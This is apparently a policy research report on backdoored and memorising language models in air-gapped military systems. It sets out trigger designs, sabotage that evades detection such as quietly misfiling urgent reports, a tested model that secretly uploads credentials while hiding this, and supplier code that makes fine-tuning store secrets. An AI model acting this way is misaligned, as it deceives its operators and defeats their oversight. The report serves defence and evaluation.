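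The method needs full access to the weights, and it chooses candidate triggers from a list of about 7,000 words, so it would be unlikely to find a trigger such as the length of the input. Adversarial training could succeed here after failing in *Sleeper Agents* because Zhao and colleagues trained against the actual triggers, while Hubinger and colleagues trained against prompts that only resembled them.

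*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to remove backdoors without finding their triggers. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown backdoor also disappears. The researchers ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights, using triggers such as a place name, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone.

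Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived partly or fully, and in some cases the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed nearly all the rest. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time. But Huang and colleagues found that the middle layers of one cleaned model still registered the original trigger.

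The approach is promising, though the researchers tested it only on ordinary backdoors and one fairly small model. It works less well when an attacker has planted several backdoors. In models with two to four, the defender erased only about 36% of them by planting another. A military user would also have to deliberately train a harmful behaviour into its own model, and in 3 of the 40 runs that behaviour still appeared 1–2% of the time after the defender had tried to remove it.

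Other clean-up methods can give false reassurance. Jin and colleagues removed parts of their fine-tuned image model that seemed inactive on clean images. This cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean images restored accuracy, but the attack's success rate rose again to 48%. One specialised tool found and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on one type of image model.

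### How a military case would differ

None of these experiments used classified data. Apart from the Claude models in *Sleeper Agents*, the largest model tested had 70 billion weights and most had 8 billion or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that armed forces are now installing. The effect of size is also unclear. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, the replication gave weak evidence of the reverse, and Zhan and colleagues found no pattern.

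Several things would make accidental removal more likely in a military case. Classified reports may differ a lot from anything the attacker prepared for, and a mismatch of that kind made the attack on handwritten digits fail. A long training run on a large archive would change the model more than a short one. A backdoor planted early in the supplier's training would also have to survive the rest of that training, although Hu and colleagues' experiments with poisoned web text show that it can.

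Other conditions favour the attacker. A state that wants to compromise an enemy's model has the money and patience to build a lasting backdoor and test it against many simulated rounds of fine-tuning. The defender may have only a few thousand suitable documents, and will probably use an adapter, a low learning rate or repeated general examples to protect the model's abilities.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends mostly on its trigger. If the trigger were something common in military work, such as the name of a weapon, it would appear throughout the training data alongside correct answers, which would tend to weaken the backdoor. A rare trigger avoids this but is harder to get into the model's input at the right time. A future date avoids both problems, because reports written before that date will seldom give it as the present, and the date arrives without the attacker doing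 anything. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was of this type.

The researchers could report attack success rates because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A military user doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one. Whether fine-tuning cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7% or leaves it at 100%, the user sees the same normal answers on ordinary work.

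## What could a hidden behaviour do with no connection to the outside?

A backdoor in an air-gapped model can do damage without sending anything out. It responds to whatever the model reads, which can include text the enemy wrote, so an attacker may be able to trigger it without connecting to the model. Isolation does largely prevent an attacker from using a backdoor for theft.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists five conditions for stealing data through a hidden behaviour:

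S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

A hidden behaviour can steal a secret only if the model has access to the secret (S), a trigger activates the behaviour (T), the surrounding software lets the model act (A), a permitted route leads out (E), and somebody can receive and decode the result (R). The symbol ∧ means "and", so removing any one condition prevents the theft. An air gap removes E, which is why the paper concludes that an isolated model can't "phone home" by itself, whatever its weights contain. The other four conditions can still hold, and sabotage needs only a trigger and, in some cases, permission to act.

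### How a trigger gets in

Text is the easiest way to get a trigger into an intelligence system. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a style of writing, such as sentences that sound like the Bible or a poem. In its example, a company uses an assistant to handle incoming emails, support tickets and uploaded documents. The supplier of the backdoored model later sends the company an ordinary-looking email that contains a few sentences in the trigger style. The military equivalent would be a radio message that the enemy expects an army to intercept, or a document that the enemy leaves for soldiers to find.

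The air gap doesn't block this route, but the army's own processing might. Software that translates foreign messages before the model reads them may well destroy a distinctive style, but a name or subject would survive.

An enemy can also arrange what a camera sees. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, Chen et al. planted backdoors in five automated driving agents, using the movements of other vehicles as triggers. They also included similar movements that should not set off the backdoor, to make ordinary traffic less likely to trigger it. A convoy driving in a particular pattern could trigger a comparable backdoor in a drone's reconnaissance model, even if the drone's data link were cut.

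Programmers in an enclave import code from outside, and a trigger can come in with it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an intelligence service whose people inside companies and government agencies add a passphrase to files that a coding model will later read. An insider could still do this behind an air gap, but an outsider would have to put the phrase in a public code library and hope that somebody imports it.

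Some triggers don't need delivery, like the company name Hu and colleagues used. For a military target, the equivalent might be the name of a unit or a weapons programme.

### Dates, events and signs of a military setting

A date can trigger a hidden behaviour even on an isolated network, because the network has its own clock. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a date trigger on a model with 4 billion weights that ran commands for programmers. The model was supposed to do only what the user asked if its standing instructions gave a date between 2015 and 2025. If they gave a date in 2026, it was also supposed to upload the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, to the attacker's cloud storage.

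The researchers repeated the test at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On average, the model attempted the upload 99.6% of the time when the date was in 2026 and 0.7% of the time when it was earlier. It told the user about the upload in only 0.16% of triggered answers.

The test was fairly easy, since the model only had to notice the year in its instructions. The test used artificial requests and covered one kind of tool and one harmful action. The model also lost some general ability, and its score on a truthfulness benchmark fell from 81% to 57%. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that a buyer could treat such a drop as a sign of tampering. But most of the drop appeared before they trained the model to hide its actions, so narrow fine-tuning of any kind might have caused it.

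An air gap would have stopped the upload, and the failed attempt to reach an outside address might have alerted security staff. The trigger would still have worked if the software included the date in the model's input. A planted command to delete files on that date would not need an outside connection.

A news event could work in much the same way, but reports of it would have to reach the model. In an intelligence system they probably would, within hours. A state could choose an event under its own control, such as the start of its offensive, so that the backdoor activated when it was most useful. The backdoor would have to distinguish a real invasion from a hypothetical one. Analysts regularly write about possible invasions in war games and contingency plans, and a backdoor that responded to those would risk early discovery. The attacker would also have to describe the event during training,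 perhaps a year or more before it happened.

Signs of the model's surroundings can be reliable triggers. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors that responded to signs such as a place name, the language of a request or a range of network addresses. The backdoors activated about 100% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent. The address range matters here because it belongs to a block reserved for private networks. An attacker who knew how an organisation numbered its machines could use the numbering to recognise its network, even without an internet connection.

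A military network offers other signs, such as message formats, unit names and the names of the model's tools. Classification markings appear on nearly every document in a classified enclave and on almost nothing in a developer's tests. This makes them an attractive trigger, but a backdoor that activated on every classified document would be easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could require two signals at once, one that identifies the setting and another, such as a particular name, that is unlikely to occur in the developer's laboratory.

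An air gap hides none of these signs from the model. It may add another, because an agent has some evidence that it is on a closed network if all its attempts to reach the internet fail.

### Harm that needs no message home

The usefulness of a backdoor behind an air gap depends mainly on what the attacker trained it to do.

| Planted behaviour | Source | What happens behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
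| Upload passwords to the attacker | Pallakonda and colleagues | Fails, and may leave a trace in the logs |
| Download and run the attacker's program | Hu and colleagues | Fails, because the agent can't reach the program |
| Email an outside party | Huang and colleagues | Fails, because the message can't leave |
| Delete a file or change a password | Huang and colleagues | Works if the agent has permission |
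| Write code with subtle flaws | Banerjee and Aarne | Works, though an attacker must reach the finished program to exploit a flaw |
| Understate an enemy's strength in analysis | Banerjee and Aarne | Works |
| Ignore a target that carries a visual marker | Banerjee and Aarne | Works if the model controls or advises the weapon |

The first five rows describe actions that somebody could find in a log or a file. A slanted summary is harder to catch because every sentence in it can be true. Suppose three of ten reports say that an enemy brigade has moved, and the model leaves them out or calls the movement unconfirmed. An analyst would have to read the original reports to notice, and the model was supposed to save them that work.

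A hypothetical example shows how little a hidden behaviour might change a model's performance figures. A model behind an air gap screens 10,000 reports a day and flags the urgent ones for analysts. About 100 are urgent, and it normally finds 90 of them. It classifies 95% of all reports correctly, and most of its errors are routine reports that it flags as urgent.

The enemy puts a marker, say an odd phrase, into radio messages that it expects the army to intercept. The marker ends up in 20 of the urgent reports each day, and a backdoor makes the model file all 20 as routine. At worst, that adds 20 errors in 10,000 decisions, so accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, from 95% to 94.8%. If the model would have found only 18 of the 20 anyway, accuracy falls by 0.18 points. Chance alone typically moves the daily figure by a similar amount:

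√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The share of urgent reports that the model finds changes much more, from 90% to 72%, but staff can measure it only by reading reports that the model rejected. If they check 200 random reports a day, in a month they should find about 17 urgent reports that the model missed, compared with about 6 if it had no backdoor. A month of checking could therefore expose the problem, but only if staff count missed urgent reports separately. In the overall error rate, those few misses would be hard to notice among roughly 300 ordinary mistakes.

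The air gap would not interrupt this attack at any step. The marker enters with the intercepted messages, which the network exists to process. The model recognises the marker and misfiles the report without contacting anyone, and the harm comes from no analyst reading that report. But the air gap does stop the enemy from learning directly whether the backdoor worked and from reading the other reports.

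### DeepSeek's code under politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides some evidence that irrelevant words in a prompt can make a commercial model's code less secure, although the evidence doesn't point to a planted backdoor. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full open-weight version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

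The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. In the model's standing instructions, they added phrases about who the code was for, which had no bearing on the task. They sent each task with each of 121 combinations of phrases five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the security of the code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after producing a detailed plan for the task. Western models almost always complied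 with such requests.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. The websites it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or about three or four times in 120 comparisons. The finding that several related phrases had significant effects is stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike does not publish a rate for each phrase.

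The grading model is a smaller concern. Its verdict on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real difference between prompts, so they can't easily explain the result. Grading errors could explain it only if the model was more likely to mark code as vulnerable because it mentioned Tibet.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

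The innocent explanation is plausible, but it should only partly reassure a defence buyer. If it is correct, a model can acquire something like a triggered fault without anyone planning it. The fault can also pass to other models. CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger effects in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. A buyer who knew only that the base model was American would have missed the connection to DeepSeek.

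An isolated model could still write flawed code, but the flaw would be harder to exploit because an outsider would first have to reach the program that contains it. That protection ends if the army installs the program on a connected system or in a vehicle that receives radio signals. Malware or a disloyal employee inside the enclave could exploit the flaw even if the program stays isolated.

### What isolation denies the attacker

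An attacker who plants a backdoor has to make every important decision in advance, as with malware written for an isolated network. The attacker may not know which version of the model the army will install, whether fine-tuning will remove the backdoor, or whether the software will include the date in the model's input.

In the attack that Hu and colleagues describe, the attacker could rewrite the downloaded program at any time to change what the backdoor did, without touching the model again. This requires a connected network, so an air gap prevents it.

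The attacker also gets little or no feedback. It can see if a drone repeatedly ignores vehicles that carry a certain marker, but it is much harder to tell whether a report was suppressed, since an army may fail to react to a warning for many reasons. An insider could provide better information, at some risk of getting caught.

Isolation also makes it hard to get data out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor that, when certain topics come up, sends a user's stored personal details to an attacker's server in a request disguised as ordinary tool use. On an isolated network, that request would not reach the server.

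In principle, a model could hide information in the wording of a report that staff later approve for release. The attacker would have to obtain the report and know how to decode it, and each report could carry only a little hidden information. A model fine-tuned on secrets might also reveal them if somebody moved its weights to a less protected network.

### Models that act through tools

A model that just answers questions can do harm only through the people who read its answers. An agent can act directly, because the software around it lets it open files, run commands or send messages. The same hidden behaviour can therefore be trivial in one system and serious in another, depending on what that software allows.

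*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* compares several arrangements. A local chat model with no tools can produce misleading text or persuade a user to disclose information, but it can't delete a file. An isolated agent can destroy whatever its permissions allow. Staff can undo the damage if the agent works in a disposable copy of the files and they keep a clean snapshot elsewhere, but they may not be able to if the agent's account can also change the backups.

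Agents can also affect one another by sharing files and stored notes. The paper gives an example with invented numbers. On average, each compromised agent on a connected network compromises 0.75 others there and 0.40 agents on a more isolated network that reads its files. Each compromised agent on the isolated network compromises 0.45 others there and 0.55 on the connected one. Neither network could sustain the spread alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Together they can, because

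0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.14

In the paper's model, the number of newly compromised agents then grows by about 9% from one generation to the next. If files could enter the isolated network but never leave it, the 0.55 would become zero and the spread would die out. Isolation can therefore stop this feedback even when contaminated files still come in. But real classified networks release some finished reports, so the benefit depends partly on how well staff check them.

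The most capable agents could do much more from inside a network than delete files. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberate way to break in, so the models had to find their own routes.

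GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Progress has been rapid. A model first completed the institute's much easier test, a small and weakly defended network, only in April 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

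The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A military network should have people and software looking for intruders, and they might well notice an agent that spent five hours probing it. The models were also doing what the testers had asked, so the results show that they can attack a network but give no reason to think that either model would do so unprompted or has a hidden aim.

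Even so, the results weaken one of the main protections that isolation provides, which is that an attacker must know the target in advance. Stuxnet's creators, for example, had to know what equipment the Natanz plant used. A capable agent can examine an unfamiliar network and change its approach when something fails, without outside instructions, so an attacker who could plant a suitable goal in one would need to know much less about the target. Planting a broad goal is still harder than planting a fixed response, and the agent would need tools, permissions and enough time to use them before anyone noticed.

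## Can secrets used in fine-tuning leak out of the model?

A model fine-tuned on secret reports can repeat parts of them to people who question it. This can happen without a backdoor, because models ordinarily memorize some of their training text. An air gap keeps outsiders from questioning the model, but it doesn't prevent leaks between people inside. A supplier's tampering can also turn this memorization into a way of collecting secrets.

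### How training text ends up in the weights

Fine-tuning makes each token of the training text more probable. Suppose a report contains the words "the source's real name is", followed by a name six tokens long. The model's chance of producing the whole name is the product of six separate chances:

P(name) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

If training has raised each chance to 0.5, the name comes out about 1.6% of the time. At 0.9, it comes out 53% of the time. A little more training can therefore turn a secret that rarely appears into one that appears in about half of attempts.

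Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening, reproduces the rest word for word. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained small models on a million passages, showing them each passage once. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly, excluding passages the base model could already complete. A model with 1.4 billion weights memorised 0.015% of passages from general web text (about 150 per million) and 4.6% of passages from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company (about 46,000 per million).

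Military reports probably resemble the emails more than the web text, since they follow templates and quote one another. But much of the text the models memorised from the emails was repeated or formulaic, such as standard headers, so the higher figure doesn't mean 46,000 secrets.

### Repetition, size and length of training

How often a secret appears in the training data strongly affects whether it leaks. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in training data, each between 1 and 50 times. They used adapters to fine-tune four models of roughly 1 to 2 billion weights. Their simulated attacker knew the text leading up to a secret and could only send prompts to the model.

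With Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker recovered 16% of the secrets that appeared 5 times in the training data, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With Gemma-3-1B, the attacker recovered only 8% at 20 appearances and 62% at 50. Training went through the data three times, so the models processed each secret three times as often as it appeared in the data. Because results differ between models, an army can't assume that a number of repetitions that was safe in a test on one model is safe for another.

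The form of the training examples matters at least as much. At OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted four-digit codes in a set of banking queries and fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights. They ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them, and scored the true one:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

A code ranked first gets the maximum score of 13.29, while a typical code that the model has never seen scores about 1. When the model had to produce a code that was missing from the input, the median score reached the maximum by 16 appearances. When the input contained the code, the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model could copy the code from the input, so training did little to store it.

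This suggests that training a model to summarise reports is safer than training it on their raw text or training it to answer questions about them from memory. It also helps explain Noor and colleagues' high recovery rates, because their examples left the secret out of the input too.

The effect also depends on when a code appears in training. For a smaller model, Schwarzschild and colleagues moved the same eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last fifth. The median score rose from 3.26 to 6.80, equivalent to moving from about 1,040th place to about 90th. With the larger model, late appearances again had more effect than early ones if the learning rate stayed constant, but less if it shrank towards the end.

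Larger models memorise more. Borkar and colleagues compared five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights and found that a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorisation rate by 2.5 to 6.8, depending on the type of text. This trend suggests that the much larger models armed forces now use would memorise even more, but five sizes are too few to extrapolate confidently.

Longer training shows the model every secret more times. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models stored more facts with each pass through the data, rapidly at first and then more slowly. A team can measure how much of the data the model has memorised after every pass, as *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) does, and stop training before that share gets too high.

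The evidence conflicts on whether adapters reduce leakage. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 texts from each model. When the training data contained 20 copies of every paper, more than half of the outputs from fully fine-tuned models contained paraphrased copying, compared with almost none from models trained with adapters. But Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned with an adapter on 20 copies of each secret, leaked 95% of them.

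The results most likely differ because the tests did. Wang and Li had their models generate text without a prompt, whereas Noor and colleagues prompted theirs with the words leading up to each secret. An adapter may therefore reduce accidental copying without stopping someone who knows what to ask. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that memorisation rose with an adapter's rank, which determines its size, and then levelled off.

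### A model that doesn't respect compartments

Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, restricted categories that people may see only if their work requires it. Clearance for one compartment does not let someone read another. If an agency trains one model on several compartments, every user queries the same weights, whichever compartments they are cleared for.

Two former CIA analysts described the problem to German in April 2026, a month after the Pentagon's plan to train on classified data became public. Brian Raymond said that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". He imagined an analyst who works on Iraq asking for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs Unstructured, which sells software for the retrieval systems that agencies could use instead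 of training models on secrets. Emily Harding, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, called the problem a "Catch-22", because a model that has seen too little can't do its job.

The concern about leaks is sound, although German overstates it by writing that the right prompt could reveal any file used in training. Most passages in the experiments did not come out word for word. But an agency may be unable to tolerate the loss of even a few agents' names, and it has no reliable way to predict which ones the model will reveal. Noor and colleagues tested three standard statistical measures of memorisation, which scored between 0.54 and 0.69 at identifying which secrets an attacker would recover (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

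An insider is also better placed than an outsider to extract secrets by questioning the model. The attacker in that experiment needed the words leading up to a secret, and an analyst knows how the agency's reports are worded and may know the name of an operation. Logs record the analyst's questions, but a question about an operation looks much like ordinary work.

Secrets can also leak by accident. An analyst might ask for a summary of one report and receive a detail that the model learned from another compartment. Unlike a retrieved passage, a detail from the weights doesn't come with its source or classification marking, so the analyst could copy it into a report for people who aren't cleared to read it.

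An agency could train the model to refuse questions outside a user's clearance. That would reduce accidental disclosures, but the secret would remain in the weights, and jailbreaks can defeat refusals. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its usual restraint. The altered model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

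### Tampering that collects secrets

An attacker can't rely on ordinary memorisation to steal a particular secret, because a fine-tuned model will usually not reproduce a password that appears once in a large archive. In 2024 researchers showed that a supplier could make the theft more likely to succeed by tampering with a model before its customer fine-tuned it.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, introduced this kind of attack at about the same time as two other groups. They altered the weights of image and text models so that later fine-tuning would store individual training examples in the weights. Anyone with the fine-tuned weights could then reconstruct dozens of those examples. Feng and Tramèr also recovered whole examples from simple models using only the models' answers. They tested full fine-tuning of models that sort inputs into categories, and left adapters to future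 work.

A privacy backdoor puts the enclave's data into a file that may later leave the enclave, whereas backdoors that alter a model's answers bring the attacker's behaviour into it.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, Nanjing University, 2026) describes an attack through a different part of the delivery, the program code that comes with some models and that the customer must run to load and train them. The researchers altered this code so that fine-tuning on the customer's own computers stored passwords, access keys and similar credentials in the weights. They assumed that training happened behind an air gap, that the attacker never saw the data or the training computers, and that the attacker could later send questions to the finished model.

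The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. The attacker recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the planted secrets character for character, and could tell real ones from strings the model had made up. Performance on the three tasks fell by less than 3%, too little for most customers to notice. An earlier attack that relied on altered weights alone recovered none of the secrets.

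Exact recovery fell to 67% with the same model when credentials made up 0.68% of the training text instead of 0.37%, though the attack still recovered 85% from a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers planted artificial secrets with recognisable formats. An agent's identity described in ordinary prose has no such format, so it would probably be harder to collect this way.

Opportunities for such an attack are common. Li and colleagues surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required the user to run custom code. An army that trains an open-weight model itself is exposed if it accepts such code without reviewing it thoroughly. A closed model also comes with its vendor's software, which the army may have no right to read.

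### How the attacker gets the secrets back

To extract a secret stored in the weights, an attacker must question the fine-tuned model or obtain its weights. Li and colleagues assumed that the customer would put the finished model online, where anyone could question it. A permanent air gap prevents this, so the stolen secrets stay on the network that already holds the originals.

But the protection lasts only as long as the model stays where it is.

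| What happens to the model | Who may gain access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a wider network | Staff with lower clearances, and anyone who has broken into that network | Question it |
| Goes to an ally | The ally's staff, and spies among them | Question it, and perhaps copy the weights |
| Falls into enemy hands on a captured device | The enemy | Read the weights and question it without limit |
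| Stays in place, but an insider works for the attacker | The insider | Question it under the eyes of the network's monitors |

Units may be tempted to move a fine-tuned model to a wider network. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from the same eight companies for both Secret and more highly classified networks. If a unit trains a useful version of one of these models on a more highly classified network, colleagues on the Secret network will already have the equipment to run it.

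Before a document moves to a less protected network, a reviewer can read it and cross out the secrets, but nobody can do this with a file of weights. Questioning the model before release helps only if somebody thinks of the right questions, and an attacker can design the model to reveal its secrets in response to a question nobody else would ask.

Further training on unclassified text is not a safe way to remove secrets from a model. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that after additional fine-tuning, versions of Meditron, a medical model with 7 billion weights, still reproduced about 70% of the exact passages that the original had memorised.

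A captured device is the worst case because it combines all the attacker's advantages. Whoever seizes a laptop near the front can question its model for months with no logs or query limits, and can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Encryption protects the weights if the device is switched off, but not necessarily if soldiers abandon it while it is running.

### Keeping secrets out of the weights

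Retrieval with access checks is the strongest defence, because the secret never enters the model's weights and tampered code has no fine-tuning run to exploit. The access checks must still work correctly, and the operator must protect the logs and any temporary copies of the documents. However, the model does not learn the wider patterns that training could teach it.

An agency that needs to fine-tune a model can train a separate adapter for each compartment and load only those that the user is cleared for. This protects secrets much more reliably than counting on the model to refuse, because an adapter trained on reports about Iraq can't reveal reports about China that were never in its training data.

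This scheme is harder to apply to people who hold several clearances. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations, too many to train an adapter for each. The software could load several adapters at once, but the agency would have to test whether they still work well together. Separate adapters also can't learn connections between compartments, which may be what senior analysts want. The scheme also fails if somebody files a report in the wrong training set.

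### Classifying the weights

The safest rule is to classify a fine-tuned model as highly as the most sensitive document in its training data, and to apply the restrictions of every compartment that data came from. American officials already mark a new document according to its most sensitive source. Under this rule, a model trained on data from ten compartments would be available only to people cleared for all ten, and there may be very few of them. This gives an agency that follows the rule a strong reason to train on less data.

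Keeping the adapter in a separate file makes the rule easier to follow, because only the adapter needs the higher protection and the supplier's base model can keep its original status. Once engineers merge the two, the whole file needs the higher protection.

It isn't publicly known how the Pentagon would classify weights trained on secret data. Whatever approach it takes, the markings on the training documents would have to be reliable. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), a Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction", and the department is now testing AI to manage the process.

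### Making training store less

Removing duplicates is easy and worthwhile, but it doesn't catch details repeated across different documents. If 20 different reports mention the same agent by name, the name still appears 20 times. Staff would have to search for the name and replace it.

In a more targeted method, Borkar and colleagues trained a program to predict, from the base model's response to each passage, which passages the model would memorise during fine-tuning. Removing the 10% most likely to be memorised before training cut memorisation by 41–50% in computer code and chat logs, and almost eliminated it in three other kinds of text. Removing a random 10% changed it by 7% or less. Performance fell only slightly. However, the passages a model memorises most easily are not necessarily those that would do the most harm if leaked.

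Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the program limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models, the method M guarantees that

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a very small number. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that example from the finished model.

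In practice, differentially private training works well against extraction. With ε set to 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted secrets in 9,600 attempts, including 960 attempts on secrets that appeared 50 times in the training data. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise was unreliable. With Gemma-3-1B, it raised the recovery rate for secrets that appeared 50 times from 62% to 83%.

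The result is better than the guarantee alone suggests. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, which permits a large difference between the two models. The guarantee also covers only a single example, so it is far weaker for a name that appears in 20 examples.

With differential privacy, Llama's accuracy on a three-way test of reasoning about sentences fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would score about 33%. Differential privacy can also fail to protect small datasets. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that on a small collection of pathology records, it sometimes increased the amount of personal data that leaked, possibly because the noise had disrupted the model.

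Differential privacy is less dependable if the supplier is hostile. Differential privacy with ε set to 4 cut recovery in the Nanjing attack to zero, though it also erased more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues point out that the supplier's code runs inside the training program and could switch the protection off. Feng and Tramèr found that with a tampered base model, an attacker could learn almost as much as the guarantee allows. They therefore consider the loose settings common in practice unsafe when the user doesn't trust the model.

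### Reviewing code and testing for leaks

Code review is the direct defence against altered code, but automatic checks may miss the changes. Four scanning tools raised no alarm about the Nanjing code. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed it 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither model ever recognised it as an attack. Li and colleagues think an expert who traced by hand how data moves through the program might find it. Training with the altered code also took about 14% longer than normal, which a careful operator could notice by comparing it with a clean run.

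It is safer to avoid the supplier's code. An enclave's engineers can choose a model that runs on standard software they have already examined, or write the loading code themselves from the published design. Slightly more than half of the 60 popular models needed no custom code, so this restriction still leaves plenty of choice. Avoiding the supplier's code prevents only the code attack, because a model that needs no custom code can still come with altered weights.

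Before a fine-tuned model is widely used, its owner can test it for leaks by planting harmless secrets in the training data and trying to extract them. Extracting one proves that the model leaks, but failing to extract any proves much less, because the result depends on the mix of planted secrets and the extraction method. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a code that appeared four times had a memorization score of 3.36 when every planted code appeared four times, but the maximum score of 13.29 when the data mixed codes with different numbers of appearances. In tests on personal data, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that a stronger method extracted more than ten times as many different items as simply supplying the text before each one.

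## Can a buyer verify a model it did not train?

A buyer can sometimes find hidden behaviour in a model, but no existing test can show that a large language model has none. Ordinary acceptance tests are the weakest, because a backdoor responds to a trigger that a tester is unlikely to try. Stronger methods reconstruct the trigger from the model's weights or monitor the model's internal activity. Most need access that vendors of closed models don't normally give.

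### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an army gives a model 10,000 questions, picked at random from the work it will do, and the model makes no dangerous mistake. If the true rate of such mistakes is p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the army can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. In general, if n tests produce no failures, the army can say with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

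A rate of 0.03% would still allow three dangerous mistakes a day in a system that handles 10,000 reports. The larger problem is that the limit holds only for inputs like those tested, and an enemy who planted a backdoor will choose inputs that are not. If the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible strings is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

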